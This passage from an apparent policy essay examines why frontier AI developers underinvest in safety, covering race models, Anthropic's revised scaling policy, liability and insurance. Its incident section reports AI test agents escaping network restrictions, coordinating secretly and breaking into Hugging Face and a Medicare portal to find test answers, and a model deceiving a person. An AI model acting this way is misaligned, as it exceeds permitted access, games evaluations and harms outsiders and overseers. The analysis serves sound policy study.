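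In the model, risk rises when the same resources are spread over more firms. A firm with no rivals will be first whatever it does, so rushing only brings the prize forward. If its money and chips are divided among ten firms, rushing also improves each firm's chance of beating the other nine, so all ten move resources from safety to speed. Their efforts to get ahead largely cancel out, but AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that this challenges the usual assumption that more competition produces better outcomes.

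The model also has a critical market size above which firms race, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well compete and hope to win.

A simple invented game shows why this can be rational. Two firms each choose whether to race or stop. The winner gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. If anyone builds AGI, there is a 30 per cent chance of doom, which destroys the prize and costs each firm 400. One firm's expected payoffs are:

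| | Rival races | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm races** | −85 | −50 |
| **Firm stops** | −120 | 0 |

Even if the firm were certain to win the race, its expected payoff would be 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if its rival is racing, the firm already faces an expected loss of 120 from doom. Joining the race adds an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 = 35, because the firm has an even chance of winning and a 70 per cent chance of avoiding doom. This reduces its expected loss to 85. Its rival has the same incentive, so both race and each expects −85, although each would get 0 if neither raced.

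Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds a similar result in a model of two players who decide when to deploy AGI. Each player would lose the same amount in a catastrophe whoever caused it, so the loss appears on both sides of the comparison between deploying and waiting, and cancels out. The expected loss of 120 cancels out in the same way in the left-hand column of the table. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe, instead of deterring the players, enlarges what he calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which they deploy although the expected outcome is negative.

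This helps to answer the objection that executives already have every reason to be careful because they would die in a catastrophe too. The prospect of dying gives an executive a reason to want everyone to stop, but much less reason to stop alone while rivals carry on. An executive who takes full account of his own death may still ignore everyone else's. In Tan's game, each player counts only its own loss, which is half the loss to society. The objection also doesn't apply to smaller accidents, because executives would survive one that cost strangers $100 billion.

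The cancellation is exact only if a firm's decision leaves the total risk unchanged. In the invented game, if a second racer raised the chance of doom from 30 per cent to more than about 38 per cent, the firm would do better to stay out. A leading developer could well raise the risk by that much, particularly if its research sets the pace for everyone else.

The game also has a better outcome in which both firms stop, since a firm whose rival has stopped prefers to stop too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models a similar situation. In Tan's summary of the result, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that the players in that model choose before the race begins, whereas his are already racing. Both could be right, because a large shared danger can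 make an agreement easier to keep without giving any firm a good reason to slow down first.

Tan proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the harm and making the winner share the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public AI project can each help in some markets. But when there are few competitors, limiting computing power can make AGI more dangerous, because firms might have spent part of the lost resources on safety.

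The race between developers could explain why they ask for rules that would bind them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for example, argues that laws requiring transparency are no longer enough and that governments need to play a larger part. A rule that binds every firm lets each one be careful without falling behind, so even a selfish firm might want one. Large companies may still be seeking rules that suit them, because a policy that reduced the number of competitors would also favour the companies already in the lead.

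Both of these models include a chance of existential catastrophe, so someone who rules that out can't use them unchanged. But the conflict between speed and safety doesn't depend on that chance. A developer that spent three more months testing could lose the same customers whether the danger was extinction or a $100 billion accident.

### Safety that customers cannot see

A careful developer could recover its costs if customers paid more for safer models. Anthropic says it believes "the market will reward" trustworthy systems, but it also calls the returns on its safety spending unclear (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*).

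Customers do notice some kinds of safety. A business whose AI agent deletes its files will look for another supplier. But it can't tell that one model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster this year and another has a 2 per cent chance, because in most years neither causes one. A developer that skipped the $300 million of work would usually have the same clean record as one that did it, and could charge less.

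The developer may not know how safe its model is either. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy in February 2026, it said its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk of them helping someone make a weapon was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

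Outside review helps only as far as the company allows. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's redactions to METR's November report made the report's findings harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the data would risk handing out "a roadmap for others to go faster". That concern is reasonable in a race, but it means competition gives developers a reason to withhold the information outsiders need to judge them.

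Better information about a model's risks would not, on its own, stop a company from taking more risk than the public wants. A bank buying the model would have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers, even if it knew exactly how likely the model was to harm them. That information would help insurers, courts and regulators more than most customers.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause and its spending on safety

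If these explanations are right, we would expect a developer to avoid costly safety commitments that its rivals don't share. Anthropic made such a commitment in the original version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* recalls that the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise.

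Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

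The company kept a narrower promise about models that can greatly speed up research in fields such as weapons or AI itself. It will delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay the model if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards.

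This fits the race model well. Anthropic promises to be careful when it has no close rival or when its rivals are careful too, which is when caution puts it at the least competitive disadvantage. But the explanation comes from the company itself, and a company that found its pledge bad for business could have given the same one. The policy also says that the situation it describes had not yet arisen. Anthropic cited other reasons too, including ambiguous tests, security standards that no company could meet alone, and the lack of federal action on AI safety.

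The pledge's history also bears on the claim that one firm's credible commitment to caution will lead its rivals to slow down. Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed its example and adopted broadly similar frameworks. But economists call a commitment credible only if the firm can't easily back out, and Anthropic could rewrite its policy with its own board's approval, which it did. An enforceable rule or agreement might therefore achieve something the pledge could not.

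The share of computing power Anthropic devotes to safety is less informative. The company published figures on how it divides its computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The company called this figure conservative because it counted computing that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work.

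The 6 per cent share alone can't show whether the company spends too little on safety. From society's point of view, a developer spends enough when another dollar of safety work would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm, and nobody knows where that point lies. Some safety work also needs researchers more than computing power. Measuring the share over several years, or at several developers, would be more informative, because the race model predicts that it will fall as the number of competitors grows.

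Tan predicts that disasters short of extinction will not slow the race, because companies will still be rewarded for coming first. Evidence from the months after the Hugging Face breach is mixed. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei called for pacing, and Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean it won't slow down alone. But OpenAI held back a new model in late September after it did poorly in safety evaluations, the Los Angeles Times reports.

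Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia both argue that AI companies will pace themselves safely, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI's decision supports their view, but it doesn't refute the externality argument, which is that companies will be less careful than the public would like, not that they will never be careful. The company in the example would willingly spend up to $100 million.

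### When the public would prefer the risk

A gap between private and social cost means the market may produce the wrong level of safety, but a particular rule wouldn't necessarily improve on it, because a rule can also require too much caution. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, distinguish the two cases with a race between firms that can each be careful or careless.

A careless firm works s times as fast as a careful one, but it runs a risk r of a disaster that destroys its prize. Suppose that the cost of safety work is small compared with the prize, and that a race between two careful firms is worth 1 in total, counting a prize that arrives sooner as worth more. If both firms are careless, the race is worth s × (1 − r). The firms are better off being careful together only when that is less than 1, which means

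r > 1 − 1/s

However, a careless firm that races a careful one takes the whole prize. A firm that thinks its rival equally likely to be careful or careless can expect 1/4 from being careful, since it gets half the prize in one case and nothing in the other. It can expect ¾ × s × (1 − r) from being careless. In the model, firms copy whichever approach does better, and they settle on care only when

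r > 1 − 1/(3s)

The paper prints both inequalities the other way round, but the payoffs lead to the versions given here. If carelessness makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, they produce three ranges:

| Risk of disaster from carelessness | Best for the firms together | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Carelessness |
| Above 78% | Care | Care |

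Bova and colleagues call the middle range the "dilemma zone". A rule that makes firms careful helps them in this zone, but below it the same rule only delays a technology that is worth the risk.

These percentages are no guide to real policy, because "society" in this calculation means only the two firms. If each disaster also harmed outsiders by as much as the prize is worth, the lower boundary would fall from 33 per cent to about 17 per cent. If the harm were nine times as large, the boundary would fall to about 3 per cent. The upper boundary would stay at 78 per cent, because the firms would ignore the harm to outsiders. Counting the public's benefits from the technology would raise the lower boundary part of the way back. Below some level of risk, the public would still rather have the technology sooner, and a regulator would have to estimate both the risk and the speed advantage to find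 that level.

Even in the dilemma zone, a badly designed rule can fail. Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay private inspectors whom AI companies must hire. Under a bounty scheme, inspectors earn money only by catching careless companies. Companies behave well when a good inspector is watching, so good inspectors catch nobody and stop investing in their tools. The companies then become careless again. Under the other scheme, the government pays inspectors regularly but takes the money back if they miss a violation. In the model, this keeps good inspectors in business, although inspectors who are too good at detecting carelessness can make companies cautious when the risk is worth taking.

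Karnofsky (2024) writes in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that if regulators write rules before anyone understands a risk, the rules may be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, but if they wait, they may have to tolerate a high level of risk. He suggests that companies try out rough safety practices early and revise them often, and that policymakers encourage this. His examples are commitments to add particular safeguards if a model reaches a particular level of ability. Anthropic's pledge to pause was part of a policy built on such commitments, and the company dropped the pledge when it revised the policy.

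## Could liability and insurance close that gap without new rules?

Liability avoids the problem of writing rules too early because it leaves safety decisions to the developer and makes it pay for any harm afterwards. A developer that expected to pay for the whole $100 billion accident in the earlier example would have done the safety work without being told to, because its private cost would have equaled the social cost. Officials would not need to estimate the risk. The developer would do that, and it usually knows more about its model than anyone outside the company.

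Sceptics have a further reason to like this arrangement. If catastrophes are as unlikely as they believe, a developer will rarely have to pay for one, so agreeing to full liability will cost it little beyond legal fees.

Economists can prove that liability leads to the right amount of care if everyone is rational and perfectly informed, markets have no other failures, and courts work as the law intends (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Frontier AI is some way from meeting these conditions, starting with the courts.

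### What a victim has to prove

In the United States, someone who sues a developer for negligence generally has to prove that it owed them a duty of care, that it breached this duty by being careless, and that the breach caused their loss.

Customers can most easily show that a developer owed them a duty of care, although their contracts may limit what they can recover. Strangers have a harder time. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the patients have to persuade a court that the developer had a duty to guard against other people's crimes, and courts recognize that duty only in some circumstances. Many American courts also reject negligence claims from strangers who lost money but suffered no injury or property damage, which could exclude most victims of faulty code that spread through the banking system.

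To decide whether there was a breach, courts can use a formula from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss and P, in the modern reading, is how much the precaution would have reduced the chance of the loss. This is the same test that decides whether safety work is worthwhile for society. A court that applies it has to estimate a probability, so negligence law hands the estimate to a judge or jury instead of avoiding it. They also have few settled industry standards to compare the developer with.

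Causation is even harder to prove, because the victim has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the accident. Suppose a developer skips work that would have cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The chance that this work would have prevented a given accident is exactly 50 per cent, which is not enough. Unless the details of an accident reveal more, a developer could skip every measure that removes half the risk or less and never lose a case. The developer could also blame the business that built a product on its model, or the person who used it.

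Strict liability would solve both problems, because the victim would only have to prove that the model caused the harm. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues that they could extend it to frontier AI without legislation. But a court would first have to accept that frontier AI carries a significant risk even when handled carefully, and people who see AI as a normal technology would dispute that.

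The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes some liability claims easier. It treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Courts can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses.

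American senators introduced bills in 2025 that would move the law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law, while the RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published certain information about their models.

Liability already costs developers a lot when the victims have a clear legal claim. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books. American copyright law sets a range of damages for each work, which authors can claim without proving how much they lost. Victims of an AI accident would usually have to prove their losses.

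### Harm that the developer cannot pay for

Winning in court is of limited use if the developer can't pay the damages. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, compares possible AI disasters with Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which is slightly more than the damage from Katrina but less than 1 per cent of the cost of the pandemic.

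Victims might not get all of that money. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under agreements it can't cancel. If it went bankrupt, its suppliers would compete with the victims for what was left. Anthropic could try to raise more by selling shares, but investors would be less keen to buy after a disaster.

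Weil proposes to charge developers before a disaster happens, by adding punitive damages to smaller cases. Suppose a kind of failure does $50 million of harm in 99 cases out of 100 and $500 billion in the other, and the developer can pay at most $100 billion. On average, every hundred failures then cause $400 billion of harm for which victims can't be compensated. A court could make the developer pay for this by adding about $4 billion to each of the 99 smaller awards.

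The developer would then have a strong reason to fix the fault after the first small accident. However, the court would need to know that one failure in a hundred ends in disaster, and liability was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary. The punitive award would also be 80 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. The method also wouldn't help if a disaster happened without a smaller accident first.

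Compulsory insurance has a similar purpose. If a developer has to insure against a $100 billion accident that has a 2 per cent chance each year, the insurer needs at least $2 billion a year to break even. If the chance is 1 per cent, it needs only $1 billion. A developer that halved the risk could therefore save up to $1 billion a year in premiums, however little money it had. The saving depends on the insurer being able to tell a safe developer from a dangerous one, because otherwise it will charge both the same.

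Friedman suggests making the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible firm cannot. Suppose a court awards $200 billion against a developer that can pay only $120 billion. The other frontier developers would share the remaining $80 billion according to how risky each was, using a formula that could include computing power and revenue. American states already use a similar arrangement to protect customers of insurers that fail.

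Developers would then have a financial reason to watch each other, share safety tools and agree on common standards. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to allow such agreements. The obvious danger is moral hazard, since firms may take more risk when someone else will bear part of the cost. His main answer is to make the responsible firm exhaust its own money before anyone else pays. He allows for exceptions, because bankruptcy could interrupt important safety work or put the firm's technology in the hands of a less careful owner.

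The scheme has limits that its design can't remove. Five firms, each with as much cash as Anthropic, would together hold about $660 billion, or 4 per cent of the cost of the pandemic. Developers may not be able to monitor rivals who keep their research secret. Friedman also acknowledges that if courts rarely hold developers liable, the other firms will have little to fear.

### Whether insurers would take the risk

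Anthropic tells prospective shareholders that insurance might not cover a catastrophe. In the prospectus for its planned stock market listing, published on 26 October 2026, it warns that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes another warning, that the company may be unable to insure some AI-related liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

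Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of the copyright settlement. He also reports that the company has promised to cover some other parties' losses without limit and is paying more to insure its directors and officers.

The prospectus is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. American law requires companies to disclose risks before they sell shares, and investors who lose money can sue over a risk that was left out, so a company's lawyers have good reason to make the list long. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News that long lists are common. Mint reports that Anthropic's takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.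 The risk factors could therefore overstate or understate what the company believes, and none of the passages about catastrophe gives a probability. The warning about insurance is a little more informative, because Anthropic already buys insurance and knows something about the market.

Anthropic also writes that frontier companies "must invest in safety and alignment", but this does not commit it to any amount. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that holding back a model for more testing could hurt the company's competitive position. Investors therefore know that safety may cost them money, but they don't know how much of that cost the company will accept.

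Anthropic's legal form might narrow the gap between private and social cost. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. An independent trust will generally be able to elect most of its directors. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce this balancing duty, so the victims of an accident could not enforce it.

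National Law Review reports that insurers are drafting broad exclusions for AI while starting to sell AI-specific policies. Cyber insurance developed in the same way. Older policies covered cyberattacks without mentioning them, then insurers excluded them and a separate market for them grew. AI insurance may develop similarly for ordinary losses, but that would not show that insurers could pay for a rare disaster costing hundreds of billions.

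Even when insurers can pay, their cover does not always make people safer. Trout explains that cover gives a company less reason to be careful, since the insurer will pay for accidents. Insurers can counter this by inspecting the company, charging more for risky behaviour or refusing to cover it. They sometimes also fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. In other cases they have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged companies to treat safety as a formality and hide information.

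Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the customer, since dissatisfied customers can already take their business elsewhere.

Trout diagnoses frontier AI differently from Friedman, who puts the inability to pay first. Trout lists other causes that discourage care in the industry, including the race for customers and the reputation that all developers share. He adds that safety research is expensive and rivals benefit from it for free, and that young firms with confident founders tend to underestimate danger. The list may not be complete, but it suggests that richer developers would not necessarily be careful enough.

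Trout proposes that lawmakers require developers to insure against catastrophes, in a way that leads to a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers. Without competitors, the insurer would not have to lower its prices or loosen its safety conditions to win business. Developers could not meet the requirement with a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research, but mandatory insurance could benefit the industry. He doubts that such an insurer would appear unless governments intervened, so his proposal, like Friedman's shared liability, would itself be a new rule.

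### A developer that disagrees about the danger

Liability can fail even if courts make no mistakes and the developer can pay all damages. Guerreiro and colleagues show why with a model in which a developer and society disagree about how much an AI system will harm people other than its users.

In the model, a tax makes the developer pay for all the harm its system actually does to others, which has the same effect as perfect liability. If the developer and society expect the same harm, the developer makes the right decisions about testing and release. If the developer is more optimistic, its expected payoff from release is larger than society's by

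(N + 1) × (Hs − Hd) × m

where N + 1 is the number of people affected, including the developer, m is the number of users, and Hs and Hd are the harm that society and the developer expect each user to cause each person. The difference disappears when Hs equals Hd. It grows with the developer's optimism, and a developer that expects no harm to others will release systems that society would rather stop.

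Suppose a system is worth $100 to each user, and the developer charges the full $100. The system will cause other people either no harm or $300 of harm per user, and nobody yet knows which. The regulator thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so it expects $150 of harm per user. The developer puts the chance of harm at 20 per cent, so it expects $60.

| Policy | What the developer expects to pay per user | Does it release the system to everyone? |
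|---|---|---|
| Pay for actual harm | $60 | Yes, although the regulator expects a net loss of $50 per user |
| Pay in advance for the harm the regulator expects | $150 | No |

Charging in advance produces the right decision about general release, but not about testing. Suppose the developer can first test the system on a small group. It loses $50 on each tester, because the tax is $150 and the price is $100. The regulator also expects a loss of $50 per tester. If the trial shows that the system is harmless, everyone can use it and the gain is $100 per user. The regulator puts the chance of that result at 50 per cent and the developer at 80 per cent, so the developer values the trial more than the regulator does and tests on too many people.

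A higher tax on trials could correct this, but the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer was, and the developer would pay less tax by pretending to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues find that when the regulator can't observe developers' beliefs, a tax per user generally leads to the wrong amount of testing.

The proposed solution is the controlled trial followed by a decision on public release. The regulator also limits the size of the trial. In the model, this achieves the best outcome even though the regulator never learns what the developer believes.

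The regulator still needs its own estimate of the risk, and the optimum in the model is defined by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If the developer is right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy will keep some useful systems from the public. The result shows how a regulator can act on its estimate when a developer disagrees, but not whose estimate is better.

The model also fits some dangers better than others. It assumes that the regulator can reverse the first release, which is impossible once a developer has published an AI model for anyone to download. It also assumes that harm grows with the number of users, but a single user could release a pathogen. A small trial would probably reveal that an AI model often gives bad medical advice, but it could easily miss a one-in-a-million disaster. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, so a trial can itself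 harm outsiders.

### How large a harm liability can handle

Liability works best when the harm can be traced to one developer's model, the victims lose enough to make suing worthwhile, and the developer can pay. An AI agent deleting a business's records is a good example, provided the contract does not exclude the claim. For such harms, the developer or its insurer can judge the risk at least as well as an official could, and the case for extra rules is weak.

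The most that a developer can pay in damages depends on its assets. In mid-2026 Anthropic could have paid for an accident costing tens of billions of dollars, but a start-up with $5 million could not pay damages above that amount. Liability for the same harm would therefore deter Anthropic much more than the start-up, even if their models were equally dangerous.

Liability can also miss small harms spread across many people. If a model costs each of ten million people $20, the total is $200 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $20. A class action can combine such claims if the victims can prove a common cause, which is difficult for harms such as the spread of false information.

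When damages exceed what one developer can pay but not what the industry and its insurers can pay together, liability has to be supplemented by compulsory insurance or shared liability. Both are new rules, but neither requires lawmakers to believe that catastrophe is likely. If it is very unlikely, premiums should be low, as long as insurers don't add a large charge for uncertainty. Rules on audits and disclosure could also make liability more effective by giving victims and insurers evidence they would otherwise struggle to get.

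A pandemic-sized disaster would cause more damage than developers and insurers could pay for, so a somewhat larger fund would add little deterrence. After human extinction, nobody could award or collect damages. Liability could reduce these risks only if courts awarded punitive damages for earlier, smaller accidents with the same cause, or if the precautions developers took against ordinary accidents also happened to prevent the worst ones.

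## What has frontier AI already cost people outside the companies?

If the externality argument is right, developers' decisions should already have caused losses for people who had no part in them, and the developers should have covered only some of those losses. Prompt discovery and full compensation would count against the argument. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 mostly fit it, although the known harm from agents exceeding their permitted scope has so far been modest.

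### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where AI researchers share models and datasets, had no part in the tests that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026 to measure how well its models could attack software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in those tests off the internet and out of contact with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around both restrictions and searched other companies' systems for the test answers. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and copied part of it into a public dataset, but none of this improved their scores.

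Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board to work together.

Hugging Face, which has about 200 employees, did most of the clean-up. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it rebuilt the affected servers, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, safety filters blocked their requests because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff finished the analysis with a model they could run themselves.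 The agents had also used strangers' accounts and taken over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI began investigating three days later, after an alert about activity on its own systems. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

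OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to one of the tests, but they decided not to stop it. On 5 July they took a compromised internal service offline, and the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

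OpenAI could also have monitored these tests. It already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many models in training and of most agents that its staff used for coding, but it did not run them here. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though that estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that protect its customers for the tests. Its reason was defensible, since it wanted to measure the models' full abilities, but it could have monitored the agents without interfering with that.

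This roughly fits the externality argument, since the protection was strongest where customers would have noticed if it were missing. But the agents also disrupted OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator access to some of them, so the company had selfish reasons to prevent the behaviour. Misjudgement therefore probably explains part of the failure.

To prevent another breach, OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training of models intended for release and made monitoring compulsory for tests of its more capable models. None of this compensated Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for $100 million of computing power for work on cyber defence and full records of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). A week later,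 Delangue said the talks were going well, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026).

He also said that Hugging Face had neither the resources nor the desire for long court battles with the largest AI developers. Liability can't make a developer careful if the people it harms don't sue. A New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September, but it sought an order against further unauthorised access rather than damages. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that Hugging Face is not a party and that OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

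### Break-ins that took weeks to discover

On 19 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It copied unpublished statistics and internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had obtained personal information.

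Documents released to the Australian parliament show how long the government took to learn of the incident. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before emailing the agency that runs Medicare, and used an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The government was slow too, but OpenAI accounts for most of the delay.

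OpenAI may have needed some of those 29 days to check what it had found. But meanwhile, someone with worse intentions could have used the weakness in the portal. Waiting had few consequences for OpenAI at the time, but it left Australians exposed to a danger they didn't know about.

The agency has since permanently shut down the portal and is moving its public data to another site, according to the Albanian news site 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare*. The incident also took up the time of ministers, security staff and a parliamentary inquiry. OpenAI apologised and promised a local task force to prevent further attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). OpenAI seems unlikely to pay a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and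 criminal penalties*, a republished news report, says that federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the prime minister called the hack minor.

OpenAI also began to monitor its models in real time during tests. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the company says this allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. Faster notice was therefore possible, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would support a legal duty to report such incidents. The government has accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare case, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that these do not yet create such a duty.

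Anthropic discovered incidents of its own only because OpenAI's admission prompted it to search its records. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The earliest break-in was in April, and none of the organisations had agreed to take part in a test. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package published by one of the models had run on 15 systems.

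Outside testers can cause similar problems. The News, a Pakistani newspaper, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model deceived a real person during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI acknowledged that one of its agents had accessed the internet in ways its instructions prohibited.

### Harm done at a user's request

Misuse is a clearer test of whether outsiders are harmed when AI does what its user asks, because it requires no failure of control. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to run an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. It said the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that a small number of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic detected the campaign itself in mid-September, then banned the accounts and told the victims and the authorities. It responded much better than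 OpenAI did to the Medicare breach, but the victims still had to investigate and repair their own systems.

Sexual images made without consent are a more personal harm. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample, and not every sexualised image shows a real person. The women in the pictures were often the first to notice and complain. Grok's developer, xAI, first restricted image generation on X to paying customers and only later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

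xAI could gain users and subscriptions from a permissive image tool, while the women humiliated by its images might never have used Grok. They could easily trace the harm to its source, but many would have struggled to prove a financial loss large enough to justify a lawsuit.

The lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm are harder to classify. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued that he had broken its terms of use. More families sued in November. Under this pressure, OpenAI introduced parental controls, and the smaller company Character.AI stopped offering open-ended conversations to children. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several families' claims, without publishing the terms.

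In these cases the person harmed was a user, so the harm isn't external in the way harm to a stranger would be. But a teenager in crisis can't judge a chatbot's safety as a business judges a supplier's, and his family took no part in his decision to use it. The conditions for a liability claim were also better than in the Medicare case, because the families had suffered an enormous loss, could name the company and were willing to sue.

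### How serious the harm has been

The agent incidents have been far less severe than the dangers people fear from loss of control. None of the published investigations described here links an agent's break-in to a death or to damage anywhere near a billion dollars. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its platform, and the Medicare files contained only aggregate figures. The deaths allegedly caused by AI followed conversations with chatbots, which had not escaped anyone's control.

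The best experimental evidence on biological misuse is also fairly reassuring. In a randomised trial published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those needed to make a virus. Some could use AI models, while the others had only ordinary internet resources. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group.

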